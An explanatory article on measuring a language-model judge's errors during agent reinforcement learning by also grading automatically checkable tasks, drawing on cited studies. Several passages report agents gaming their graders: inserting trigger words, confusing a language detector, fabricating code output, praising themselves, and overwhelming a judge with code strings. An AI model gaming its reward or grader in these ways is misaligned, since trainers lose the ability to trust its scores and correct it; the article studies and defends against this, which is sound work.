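# Using Automatically Checkable Tasks to Measure a Language-Model Judge's Errors During Agent Training

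## Training an agent on judged tasks and checked tasks

In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts a task, something grades the attempt, and the trainer adjusts the model to make highly graded attempts more likely. Developers use this method to train agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Programs cannot grade much of the work that people want from agents, so trainers have another language model, the judge, grade it. Judges make mistakes, and training can reinforce behaviour that the judge wrongly grades highly. One way to track these mistakes is to have the judge also grade tasks whose outcome a program can check, and to count the disagreements between judge and program as training goes on.

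An agent might be trained both to fix software bugs and to write research reports. The trainer can grade a bug fix by running the project's tests on the changed code. A report on the cost of heat pumps in rented flats has no such tests, so someone has to read it and decide whether it answers the question and whether its sources support its figures. A training run produces far too many reports for people to read, so a language-model judge grades them. If this judge passes nearly any report that opens with a confident summary table, the agent will sooner or later write such a table, earn the reward, and be more likely to write another after the next update. The average reward will rise, and the trainer won't be able to tell from the rewards alone whether the reports have improved.

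NVIDIA's developers encountered a version of this problem while developing *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a large open model. As their models grew more capable, the models increasingly exploited weaknesses in the model that graded their chat answers, particularly when the grader was smaller or weaker than the model it graded. The developers responded by building a larger grader.

### One step of training

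In each training step, the trainer draws a batch of tasks and the agent attempts each one several times. The attempts differ because a language model picks its next word partly at random. A complete attempt is called a rollout. For a bug-fixing task, it includes every file the agent opened, every command it ran and the patch it produced. A grader then assigns each rollout a number called the reward, which in the simplest case is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

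What the agent learns depends on how that reward compares with others. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and that many open recipes have since adapted, the trainer sets each rollout against the other rollouts of the same task. DeepSeek's developers sampled 16 per question, with 32 questions to a step. The comparison yields the rollout's advantage. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$ it is

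$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)+\epsilon}$$

where std is the standard deviation and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The mean shows how the agent usually does on this task, so a positive advantage marks a rollout that did better than usual.

In this example, which leaves out the division for now, the agent has written four reports on the same topic, and only report A is good. The table gives the rewards and advantages when the grading is correct and when the judge wrongly passes report B.

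| Report | Reward, correct grading | Advantage | Reward, B wrongly passed | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (good) | 1 | +0.75 | 1 | +0.50 |
| B (bad) | 0 | −0.25 | 1 | +0.50 |
| C (bad) | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.50 |
| D (bad) | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.50 |

The judge's one mistake changes all four advantages. Report B gets the same advantage as A, the good report, whose own advantage falls by a third. C and D, which are no worse than B, are penalized twice as much. If the judge had passed all four, every advantage would be zero, so a judge that is equally lenient towards every report on a topic wastes the group but doesn't steer the agent. Leniency does harm when the judge applies it to some reports and not others.

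Dividing by the standard deviation rescales these figures. With correct grading, A's +0.75 becomes about 1.73 or exactly 1.5, depending on whether the formula for the standard deviation divides by four or by three. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on the update rule, lists that convention among the things that affect the estimate. The division also enlarges advantages most in lopsided groups. A lone success among 16 rollouts has an advantage of 0.94 without it and 3.87 with it, while a success in a group where half the rollouts succeed goes only from 0.5 to 1. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open model with a fully published training recipe, leaves the division out for this reason. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that rare successes on hard questions, which may be valuable signal, then count for less. On judged tasks, however, the lone pass among 16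 may be the judge's mistake, and the division would make the push towards it about four times as strong.

The trainer finishes the step by changing the agent's weights to make the words in rollouts with positive advantage more probable and the words in rollouts with negative advantage less probable. A limit keeps any single step from changing the probabilities too much. The updated agent then attempts the next batch. *Olmo 3* reports running 750 such steps for its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model and later extending the run to 2,300.

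### Checks and judges

A check is a program that decides, without a language model, whether an agent succeeded at a task. A task with a check is a checked task. The simplest check compares the agent's answer with a reference answer. For maths problems, the *Olmo 3* recipe converts the agent's final answer to a standard form, uses an algebra library to compare it with the reference answer, and returns 1 or 0. When the answer is a computed number, the check can allow a margin of error, typically 0.0001 in *Ignorance or Incompetence?* (2026), a paper on building tasks for agents.

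Code can be checked with unit tests, which run the code and compare its behavior with the expected behavior. When NVIDIA's developers trained *Nemotron 3 Ultra* on software repair, the agent worked in a copy of a code repository for up to 200 turns. It then received a binary reward based on tests it could not see. The developers had to delete the repository's later history and block downloads from GitHub, because the agent could otherwise pass the tests by finding and copying the real fix.

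Some tasks ask the agent to change something, such as a booking, a spreadsheet or a setting, so there is no answer to check or code to run. The check instead inspects the state in which the agent left its environment. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), each task comes with a program that tests conditions on the final state, for instance that it includes the name "Reed-Hill Apartments", and the reward is 1 only if they hold. *UI-Mate* (2026), on agents that operate graphical interfaces, requires at a minimum that such programs return 0 on the untouched starting state and 1 on a reference state in which the task is complete. A program can meet this standard and still test conditions that don't match the instruction, which is one of several ways checks go wrong.

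Judged tasks have no automatic check, so the judge's grade is the only reward available. NVIDIA's documentation for its training toolkit NeMo Gym describes how the grade is produced. Software pastes the task and the agent's output into a prompt, sends the prompt to the judge, searches the reply for one of two agreed labels and converts the label into a number. The documentation's example deals with models that refuse harmless requests, such as how to kill a Linux process. The agent earns 1 for complying helpfully, 0 for refusing and 0.5 if the judge's reply contains neither label.

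A single verdict on a ten-page report doesn't show what the report did well or badly, so trainers often use a rubric, a list of criteria that the judge marks one by one. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), a language model writes the rubric beforehand from the task's instruction. If the instruction asks for exactly three bullet points and a mention of Paris, the rubric has a criterion for each. For the heat-pump report, the criteria might be that it separates purchase costs from running costs and that every price has a source.

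The marks still have to be combined into one reward, and recipes differ on how. *Ignorance or Incompetence?* provides for multiplying them, so that one failed criterion brings the reward to 0. An agent with an independent 90% chance of meeting each of ten criteria would then earn the reward in only about 35% of its rollouts. *Cowork-Gym* (2026), a system that generates simulated office work, uses a weighted combination and caps the score when the agent crosses a red line.

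For some tasks, the judge also has a reference answer to compare with the agent's answer. Without one, its grade depends on the judge model's own ability to recognize a good answer. The *Olmo 3* recipe judges chat answers both with and without references, with scores from 0 to 1. *Kimi K2* (2025), a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, judges its own creative writing and answers to open-ended questions by comparing them in pairs against a set of rubrics, which produces a ranking.

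Much of the literature uses the word "verifier" for both checks and judges. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, sorts verifiers into answer checkers and execution-based checkers, which are checks, and model-based verifiers, which are judges. The "learned verifier" of *Soft-SVeRL* is a judge, and the "hybrid verifier" of *Cowork-Gym* combines a check and a judge on the same task. The term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" no longer guarantees a check either, since *Olmo 3* uses it for a recipe that sends a fifth of its prompts to a judge.

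### How a mixed run sends each task to its grader

Large training runs already mix checked and judged tasks because developers want one model that is good at many things, not because they want to measure the judge. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes a single run over maths, coding, search, chat and other environments, with scores on a wide range of benchmarks rising throughout. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) raised the count to 21 environments and 37 datasets, including instruction-following tasks with rewards from a fixed rubric. The *Kimi K2* developers wanted every domain to benefit from reinforcement learning, so they trained on subjective tasks alongside maths and software repairs with tests, and used rollouts from the checked tasks to update the judge. However, adding environments leaves fewer samples per domain in each batch, and the *Nemotron 3 Ultra* developers followed their mixed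 run by training more than ten specialised models and distilling their skills into the main one.

The *Olmo 3* recipe shows the routing in full. Its reasoning models trained on 104,869 prompts:

| Domain | Prompts | Grader | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 30,186 | Check: comparison with a reference answer | 1 or 0 |
| Precise instructions | 30,186 | Check: a function for each constraint in the prompt | 1 if all hold, otherwise 0 |
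| Code | 23,110 | Check: test cases | Share of tests passed, or 1 only if all pass |
| General chat | 21,387 | Judge, with or without a reference answer | Between 0 and 1 |

The judge is Qwen3 32B, an open model from Alibaba, with its extended reasoning switched off. About 80% of the prompts in the mixture are checked tasks, so a trainer could use many of them to compare the judge with a check. The recipe doesn't make this comparison. It sends each prompt to the grader for its domain, so the chat judge never grades a maths problem.

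Changing which grader scores a task takes little engineering. *One RL to See Them All* (2025) describes a training recipe for models that handle images, in which every task carries a small record listing its grader, the weights of its reward components and its source dataset. The trainer reads this record, so it needs no special code for maths or object detection. All the tasks in that recipe are checked tasks, but the same kind of record could just as easily list two graders. The recipe also tracks rewards separately for each dataset, because the average over the mixture can look stable while the reward on one dataset collapses.

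### The audit

For a fraction of the rollouts on checked tasks, the trainer runs both the check and the judge, which grades the work as if no check existed. If the two grades differ, the judge has made a mistake, unless the check is wrong. The trainer tracks the rate of these mistakes throughout training and uses it as an indication of how well the judge grades tasks that have no check.

That last inference assumes that the tasks a program can grade are like the tasks it can't, and there is some reason to doubt this. NVIDIA recommends a program for exact matches, multiple-choice questions, executable tests and known sequences of tool calls, and a judge for semantic equivalence, rubric-based quality and finer points of safety and style. Tasks therefore tend to get a judge because success is hard to specify, which may also make them harder to judge. For example, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* describes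 office assignments as requiring both a correct conclusion and a deliverable that follows professional conventions the instructions leave unstated.

A single task can have both checked and judged parts. In the instruction-following tasks of *Kimi K2*, a program tests constraints such as length while a judge assesses requirements that need more interpretation, and *Cowork-Gym* divides its office assignments in a similar way. A research report also has checkable parts, such as whether the total in a table matches the source data. It is still a judged task because no program can decide whether the whole report succeeded, but a judge that misreads tables in checked tasks will probably misread them in reports too.

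The summary table from the opening example is a harder case. If the judge passes any report that begins with one, the audit can detect the mistake only when the agent also writes summary tables while repairing code.

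## What a judge's error rate is and why it changes during training

A judge can pass a rollout that failed, or fail a rollout that succeeded. Trainers keep a separate rate for each mistake. The false positive rate is the share of failed rollouts that the judge passes, and the false negative rate is the share of successful rollouts that it fails. Suppose that a judge and a check have both graded 1,000 rollouts, and that the check is right every time:

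| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful rollouts | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Failed rollouts | 80 | 720 | 800 |

The false positive rate is 80 out of 800, or 10%, and the false negative rate is 10 out of 200, or 5%.

Two other figures are easy to confuse with these rates. Overall agreement is the share of rollouts on which the judge and the check give the same grade, here 910 of 1,000, or 91%. The share of rewarded rollouts that are failures is 80 of 270, or 30%. Both figures change with the agent's success rate, even if the judge doesn't change. If the agent later succeeds in 800 of 1,000 rollouts and the judge's two error rates stay the same, agreement rises to 94% and the share of rewarded rollouts that are failures drops to 2.6%. Someone who watched only the latter figure would think the judge had improved a lot. A useless judge can also have high agreement. If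 an agent succeeds at 5% of its tasks, a judge that fails every rollout agrees with the check 95% of the time.

Youden's J, an index that also serves to rate diagnostic tests, combines the two error rates:

$$J = 1 - \text{false positive rate} - \text{false negative rate}$$

In the example, J is 0.85. Gupta and Joshi explain why J matters for training. On average, the judge gives failed rollouts a reward equal to the false positive rate, and successful ones that rate plus J. Subtracting the group's mean removes the shared amount but keeps the gap of J between success and failure. A perfect judge would produce a gap of 1, so updates push the agent in the right direction at 85% of full strength, before the further factor from dividing by the standard deviation. At J = 0 the rewards carry no information about success, and below 0 failed rollouts get higher rewards on average than successful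 ones.

Judges with similar values of J can err in opposite directions. Gupta and Joshi's survey includes a language-model verifier for maths answers with a false positive rate of 33.6% and a false negative rate of 16.2%, which makes J about 0.50. The reward model AceMath-7B-RM, on different test data, had rates of 2.0% and 39.2%, for a J of about 0.59. The direction of the errors matters even when J is equal. The survey also summarizes code-generation experiments by Rad and colleagues, in which agents trained with J at 0.3 scored 14.6 when the errors were mostly false positives and 16.0 when they were mostly false negatives, compared with 20.8 with no added errors.

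This assumes that a judge's mistakes depend only on whether the rollout succeeded. Under that assumption, agents can learn despite many errors. Lv and colleagues, also in the survey, flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 5% to 72% on a maths benchmark, compared with 76% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, where J is still 0.4.

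### Errors that depend on a feature of the output

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) separates random errors from systematic ones. Random false positives are equally likely on every failed output, and random false negatives are equally likely on every successful one, so the agent can't do anything to attract or avoid them and the error rates stay constant throughout training. Systematic errors depend on the task or the output, for instance on the output's format or a particular word in it. If the agent can learn to produce whatever triggers a false positive, the error is exploitable, and the false positive rate can rise even though the judge's weights and prompt stay the same.

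Take a judge that passes 80% of failed outputs that have a certain feature, such as the opening summary table in the heat-pump reports, and 5% of other failed outputs. If 2% of failed outputs have the feature, the false positive rate is

$$0.02 \times 0.80 + 0.98 \times 0.05 = 0.065$$

If training raises the feature's share to 60%, the rate becomes

$$0.60 \times 0.80 + 0.40 \times 0.05 = 0.50$$

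The rate has gone from 6.5% to 50% even though the judge has not changed. Before training, only a quarter of the judge's false positives involve the feature, so a trainer who measured 6.5% would have little reason to look for it.

The feature spreads because the judge's mistakes on it all reward the same thing. The judge's other mistakes reward outputs that have little in common, so they don't add up from one update to the next. In a step of 256 rollouts of which 80% fail, about four failed outputs would have the feature and the judge would pass three of them. *Which Loopholes Get Found* (2026) uses counts like these to try to predict, before training, which of a judge's errors an agent will exploit. Its target is about one wrongly rewarded response per step, or 300 over a 300-step run, because an agent exploited a deliberately flawed judge at roughly that scale. If the same total applied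 here, the agent would reach it in about 90 steps, and sooner if the feature spread.

### Errors added to an exact grader

To see what different errors do to training, Egashira and colleagues started with a grader that makes no mistakes and added one rule for making them at a time. The tasks were sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so a program always knew the true answer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for up to 500 steps with 256 rollouts a step, four on each of 64 questions, and computed the error rates from those same rollouts. In effect, they ran an audit in which every training rollout had two grades. Afterwards they tested the agents on 500 new questions:

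| Error added to the grader | Qwen3-1.7B, % correct | OLMo3-7B, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Passes a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Fails a random 50% of right answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Fails right answers in one common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Passes wrong answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Passes any output with the word "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
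| Passes any output with the word "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors and systematic false negatives caused what Egashira and colleagues call delay, in which the agent learns more slowly but ends up close to the performance it would otherwise have reached. However, OLMo3-7B finished 13.5 points lower when the grader marked half of its correct answers wrong. Agents can learn to avoid a systematic false negative. When the grader rejected every answer written in English, the false negative rate started near 100% and then fell quickly, because Qwen3-1.7B switched to Chinese and OLMo3-7B learned to confuse the language detector.

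Systematic false positives did far more damage. When the grader accepted answers within 10% of the truth, or outputs with the word "Certainly", the agent improved at first and then plateaued. With the 10% margin, the false positive rate reached nearly 100% by about step 50, so almost every rollout was rewarded and the agent had little left to learn from. Accepting outputs with the word "python" caused a collapse, in which the agent lost the ability it had started with. The agent began to write code it could not run and make up the output, rather than simply inserting the word into its usual working.

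Egashira and colleagues explain the difference between "Certainly" and "python" with a quantity that they call conditional advantage. For a trigger $t$, they take the set $S_t$ of outputs that contain it and average their advantages, computed with the exact grader:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

A positive value means that outputs with the trigger tend to be better than the other attempts at the same question. They then made about 60 three-word phrases into triggers, with one training run for each. Before training, these phrases occurred in 5% to 15% of outputs. Four of the runs illustrate the pattern:

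| Trigger phrase | Conditional advantage | Share of outputs before training | True success rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |

The phrases with positive conditional advantage occur in sound working, so the agent learned them along with correct arithmetic and then plateaued. "Let me verify" and "reason step by" have almost the same negative conditional advantage, but the results were very different. "Let me verify" was rare, and the agent learned to answer correctly without it. "Reason step by", which comes from the prompt, was twice as common, and the agent ended up repeating the prompt instead of solving the problem.

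The error rate at the start of training would not have been enough to predict these outcomes. In one comparison, Egashira and colleagues cut the accepted margin in half, so that the grader passed near misses on only one side of the true answer. This grader made strictly fewer mistakes at the start, yet the agents trained with it ended up worse, probably because the one-sided reward taught them to overestimate or underestimate. The initial value of J doesn't predict the outcome either. A grader that rejects everything in English starts with J close to 0 but only delays training, while some runs that collapsed started with J close to 1, because the grader had a very low false positive rate and no false negatives.

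Real judges rarely err every time a feature appears, and how often they do can change the result. When the "python" rule applied to only 80% of the outputs containing the word, training was delayed for a long time but did not fully collapse. At 50%, the agent did not exploit the rule. The plateaus also became milder as the rules applied less often. The outcome also depended on the starting model. A version of Qwen2.5-1.5B already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python" during training, so the rule had no effect on it. These results come from single, hand-written errors on arithmetic, but the main patterns held across three random seeds and on a 32-billion-parameter model.

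### Judges that failed in training

Judges with no planted error have gone wrong in similar ways on maths problems with known answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compares rule-based checks with language-model verifiers. On a fixed set of answers, the models were more accurate because the rules rejected many right answers in unexpected formats, more than 40% of them in one test. In training, the rules did better. According to Egashira and colleagues, the agents exploited the model-based verifiers and ended up worse. Gupta and Joshi add that the judge's rewards diverged from the exact grades near step 450. The exploited verifier writes out its verdict, while one that only outputs a score remained robust. A trainer who chose the most accurate grader on the fixed set would therefore have chosen a worse one for training.

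Gupta and Joshi also describe an experiment from *AdvJudge-Zero* in which a pass-or-fail judge supplied the rewards for training on the MATH dataset. Five of the ten runs collapsed, most of them because the agent had settled within about 170 steps on outputs that contained no attempt at a solution. The runs differed only in their random seeds, so any error rate measured before training would have been the same for all ten. Only a measurement on the agent's outputs during training could have distinguished the runs that collapsed from those that didn't.

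Agents vary widely in how quickly they find a judge's error. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes eight training runs of Qwen3-4B, one for each combination of two prompt types (instruction-following and health questions) and four output features (certain words, a blessing, self-praise and a set format). In each run, a larger model graded the outputs against rubrics, and a second judge added a bonus of 0.5 whenever it detected that run's feature. The agent exploited the bonus in six of the runs. Wang and colleagues date the start of exploitation to the step at which the biased reward had diverged from the unbiased one and the feature had become common among high-scoring outputs.

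| Prompts | Rewarded feature | Step at which exploitation began | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Blessing | 68 | 1.02 |
| Health | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Set format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature occurs in good outputs and in bad ones, and a value below 1 means that it is more common in bad ones. Within each set of prompts, the agent found features with a higher ratio sooner. This fits the finding on conditional advantage, since an agent that is learning to do the task well also produces more of the features that accompany good work. Six runs are few for such a claim, and the ratio doesn't explain every result. Wang and colleagues suspect that in the two runs without exploitation,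 the feature was too rare for the agent to find.

Once exploitation began, the feature's frequency usually rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. The exception was the set format, which Qwen3-4B produced only 66% of the time even when the prompt asked for it. The agent that learned to praise itself later scored 36.1 on a health benchmark, compared with 47.4 for an agent trained without the bonus. Because exploitation sometimes started late, a trainer who compared the judge with the check for only the first 400 steps would have missed self-praise on both sets of prompts.

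### Why a stronger judge can't replace the check

In those experiments, the reference for true quality was a language model, the judge without the bonus. If a language model were a good enough reference in general, a strong judge could audit a smaller one on any task, including tasks that no program can check. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested something very close to this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They treated gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI, as the "gold-standard" judge and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores from 0 to 9. They then trained agents on the smaller judges' rewards for up to 1,200 steps and had gpt-oss-120b score the results.

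Some of the small judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned in writing first. Agents exploited the judges that didn't reason at every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The agents' rewards rose towards the maximum of 9 while the gold judge's scores fell, and using a larger judge only delayed this. An audit against the gold judge during training would have caught the problem, but measuring agreement before training would not have. The 14-billion-parameter judge that didn't reason initially agreed with the gold judge slightly more than the 4-billion-parameter judge that did (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement).

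With the reasoning judges, the gold judge's scores rose along with the rewards, slowly at first and then steeply after about 700 to 1,000 steps. Liu and colleagues then read more than 100 outputs from the agent based on Llama-3.1-8B and found the same strategy in each, which earned high marks without doing what the user had asked. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to target the strategy did not help. The outputs also misled GPT-4.1, the judge of a separate benchmark called Arena-Hard. This 8-billion-parameter agent scored 89.6% on the benchmark's creative writing tasks, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Agents built on two other models did not do as well on Arena-Hard.

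An audit against the gold judge would therefore have found few errors just as the agent stopped doing its tasks. The agent never trained on the gold judge's scores, but the small judges had learned from the gold judge, and language models tend to share weaknesses anyway. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that the votes of nine leading models used as judges are equivalent to only about two independent votes. A program that compares a final number with a reference answer gives the same grade regardless of the surrounding text. It also makes errors, but they are unlikely to be the same as the judge's.

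### When the rate rises without exploitation, and when it holds

The false positive rate is an average over failed rollouts, and an agent fails in different ways as it improves. Its remaining mistakes may be subtler and harder for the judge to spot, so the rate can climb without the agent exploiting anything. Gupta and Joshi's survey cites a study by Zhou and colleagues of a verifier without reference answers. The verifier rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong solutions but only 17% of a strong model's, so its false positive rate was 32% for the weak model and 83% for the strong one. Zhou and colleagues compared finished models rather than following one agent through training, and the survey treats the effect as a hypothesis for judges that do have a reference answer.

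Some systematic errors, however, do not grow during training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines unit tests that pass some wrong programs. In 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was wrong, so wrong programs received all of the positive advantage. Yet the false positives did not grow over 800 steps, and Gupta and Joshi report that the agent's accuracy on held-out tests did not suffer. The agent kept making the kinds of mistake it had made before training. A likely reason is that each weakness was specific to one task's tests, so the agent had no single trick it could use on other tasks.

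The best evidence that a learned grader can stay accurate while an agent trains on its grades comes from *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026). The grader is a critic, a network that estimates from the text so far how likely a rollout is to succeed. Li and colleagues first trained it on maths problems with exact grades, then froze it and used it as the only source of reward for 310 to 378 further steps. The agent did about as well as one that kept receiving exact grades, averaging 41.1% against 41.8% over four benchmarks. To test whether the critic became less accurate, they measured how often it scored a correct rollout above an incorrect one at different points in training. They found no significant trend, with changes between −0.006 and +0.002 per 100 steps on a scale from 0 to 1.

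This critic had the unusual advantage of training on 563,200 graded rollouts by earlier versions of the same agent, so the later rollouts differed little from those it had already seen. Li and colleagues also had to convert its score into a pass or fail, with a correction for length. When they used the raw score as the reward, the agent's answers shrank by 73% within 100 steps. They tested only one 4-billion-parameter model family, and only on maths.

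The error rate changed even though the ranking stayed intact. The critic's cutoff for a pass was fixed at the start, when its pass rate was 0.5 to 1 point above the agent's true success rate. By step 300 the gap was 4.5 to 5.4 points, which Li and colleagues attribute to increasing false positives. A little under half of the rollouts were failures, so if the false negative rate stayed the same, the false positive rate rose by roughly nine points.

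## How checked tasks are mixed into training

Companies that pay many people online to label data can't check every label, and some workers are careless. A common remedy is to mix in gold questions, whose answers the company already knows. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018), a survey of such methods, explains that the company writes these answers in a fixed form beforehand, so a program can check the workers' responses and estimate how accurate the output is and how far to trust each worker. Mixing checked tasks into an agent's training applies the same idea to a language-model judge, and each rollout that a program can also grade serves as a gold question.

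*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) reports a rule of thumb, from research on tasks such as guessing a product's price, that the number of gold questions should be the square root of the number of labels the worker provides. A judge that grades 256 rollouts a step for 500 steps provides 128,000 labels, so the rule gives about 358 gold questions, fewer than one per step. That might be enough for a worker whose error rate stays the same. In one of Egashira and colleagues' runs, however, the false positive rate went to nearly 100% in 50 steps, and the rule would have placed only about 36 gold questions in those steps. If the trainer applies the rule to each step separately, it gives 16 double-graded rollouts out of 256.

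When the pool of gold questions is small, the company also has to repeat them, and workers start to flag the repeats. Checked tasks have less of this problem because the check works on whatever the agent produces, so every new rollout is a new item with a known answer. These items also reflect what the agent is doing at that point in training.

*Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents, used its verifier as the reward in reinforcement learning experiments. The verifier relies on a language-model judge for part of its decision. On search tasks, where success takes a single write action, the agent learned to put strings of increasingly complex code into that action. The strings overwhelmed the judge, which passed them. *Gaia2* fixed this by adding a style check that works for any task. It also tests the verifier on reference actions altered in ways known to preserve or destroy correctness. These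 altered actions can serve as gold questions because the right verdicts are known, but people have to write them in advance and are unlikely to include a trick the agent hasn't found yet.

### One audited step

Suppose that each batch has 64 tasks with four rollouts each, and that the trainer sets the audit share at 25%. One training step then goes as follows:

1. Draw 48 judged tasks and 16 checked tasks, each at random from its own pool.
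2. Run the agent four times on every task, which gives 192 rollouts on judged tasks and 64 on checked tasks.
3. Send all 256 rollouts to the judge. Its prompt contains the task and the rollout, and leaves out the reference answer, the hidden tests and the check's result.
4. Run the check on each of the 64 rollouts from checked tasks, before the software resets the environment.
5. For each of these 64, record the training step, the type of task, the judge's grade, the check's result and the rollout itself.
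6. Turn the grades into rewards and advantages, and update the agent.

In a run where most tasks have checks, the batch would also contain checked tasks that are scored only by their checks, as they are now. Those tasks train the agent but don't count towards the audit share.

The judge has to grade the checked tasks without the reference answer because it won't have one on most judged tasks. Comparing two numbers is easier than deciding whether an argument is sound, so a judge with the reference answer would make fewer mistakes on the checked tasks, and the audit would underestimate its error rate on the others. If the trainer supplies references for some judged tasks, as the *Olmo 3* recipe does for part of its chat data, the audit needs a matching group of checked tasks with references and a separate error rate for each group.

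If the judge gives a score instead of a pass or fail, the trainer has to choose a cutoff before the run and keep it fixed. Recording the type of task matters because the judge may be reliable on maths and poor on code, and the average over both would depend on the mix of tasks in the batch. Keeping the rollout lets someone read the disagreements later and look for a feature they share.

The checked tasks should also be new to the agent. An agent that has already trained on a task may have memorized its answer, and its failures there would no longer resemble its failures on unfamiliar tasks. Egashira and colleagues used each of their 32,000 questions only once over 500 steps, so that repeated questions wouldn't distort their error rates.

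An audit mainly adds judging time, since the checks usually run anyway. In the *Olmo 3* mixture, a 10% audit share would add about 10,500 prompts to the 21,387 chat prompts the judge already grades, raising its workload by about half. How much this slows training depends on the judge's size and on how many rollouts it reads. Gupta and Joshi give two figures from maths training that indicate the range. A verifier that tried rules first and then a language model lengthened training by 25.7%, while TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier that runs only when the rules reject an answer, added 6% to the time per step.

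### Which grade becomes the reward

On checked tasks, the trainer can use the check's result or the judge's grade as the reward, or it can leave the rollouts out of the update. This choice affects how the agent behaves on those tasks, and therefore what the audit measures.

The judge in the earlier example, which passes 80% of failed outputs with a certain feature, such as an opening summary table, and 5% of the others, has a false positive rate of $0.05 + 0.75f$, where $f$ is the share of failed outputs with the feature. Suppose that the agent has learned to put the feature in 60% of its failed outputs on judged tasks, so the true rate there is 50%. The audit measures the rate on checked tasks, where $f$ may be different. The shares in this table are made up, but they show the direction in which each choice is likely to push the reading:

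| Reward on checked tasks | Failed outputs with the feature, checked tasks | Rate the audit reads | True rate on judged tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The check's result | 5% | 8.75% | 50% |
| None (no update) | 30% | 27.5% | 50% |
| The judge's grade | 60% | 50% | 50% |

Developers include checked tasks because the check's result is the most accurate reward available. Using it as the reward also removes the agent's incentive to exploit the judge on those tasks. An agent that writes a summary table above a broken patch gets 0, and if tables tend to accompany broken patches, the updates make them rarer. On research reports, the same table keeps earning rewards. GRPO computes advantages within each task, so those on patches don't offset those on reports. The agent can learn to write tables in reports and omit them from patches, and the audit will then show 8.75% while the judge passes half of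 the bad reports.

This gap won't always appear, because the same weights produce both the reports and the patches, and a habit learned on one kind of task can carry over to the other. This is more likely the more similar the two kinds of task are.

When the judge's grade is the reward, the agent has the same incentive on every task. If it can write the feature into a patch as easily as into a report, the two rates should rise together. However, the trainer is then rewarding wrong answers on tasks where the right reward was available, and the damage can be as serious as the collapse over the word "python". A trainer who chooses this option will want a small audit share, which makes the measurement less precise. The measurement can also be too low if the feature is natural in reports but awkward in code.

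Leaving the audited rollouts out of the update avoids both problems, because the agent gets neither a wrong reward nor a reason to treat the checked tasks differently. The checks can also run late, because the update doesn't depend on their results. However, the audit's results then depend entirely on spillover, meaning how much the habits learned on judged tasks show up on tasks that the agent never trains on. The audited rollouts also take as much compute to generate as any others and teach the agent nothing. Egashira and colleagues computed their rates from training rollouts because generating separate ones would have substantially reduced the number of steps they could run.

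*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) uses a similar arrangement for tasks graded against rubrics. One model supplies the training rewards, and a stronger "golden" model evaluates the agent's responses to held-out prompts. The paper compares the two models' verdicts on the same responses and criteria. It also warns that agreement with the golden model does not show that a verdict is correct, whereas a program with the right answer could.

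A trainer could combine the options by rewarding nine out of ten checked tasks with the check's result and the tenth with the judge's grade, and running the audit only on the tenth. This keeps most of the accurate rewards but does little to improve the measurement. On checked tasks, a failed patch would earn a reward 8% of the time with the feature and 0.5% of the time without it, a difference of 7.5 percentage points. The difference on judged tasks is 75 points, so the agent has only a tenth of the incentive to put the feature into patches for checked tasks. The audit will probably measure an error rate not much higher than it would if the check decided every reward.

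### Alternating a flawed grader with an exact one

Egashira and colleagues tested a related mixture, in which the exact grader replaced the flawed one at regular intervals while every step used the same kind of arithmetic question. They wanted to know whether occasional correct rewards could keep a run from plateauing or collapsing.

Using the exact grader for one step in every ten, or 50 steps in a run of 500, mostly removed the plateaus that some errors had caused. The agents still learned more slowly than with an exact grader throughout. For the error that had caused a collapse, this schedule only slowed the collapse slightly, but using the exact grader every second step prevented it.

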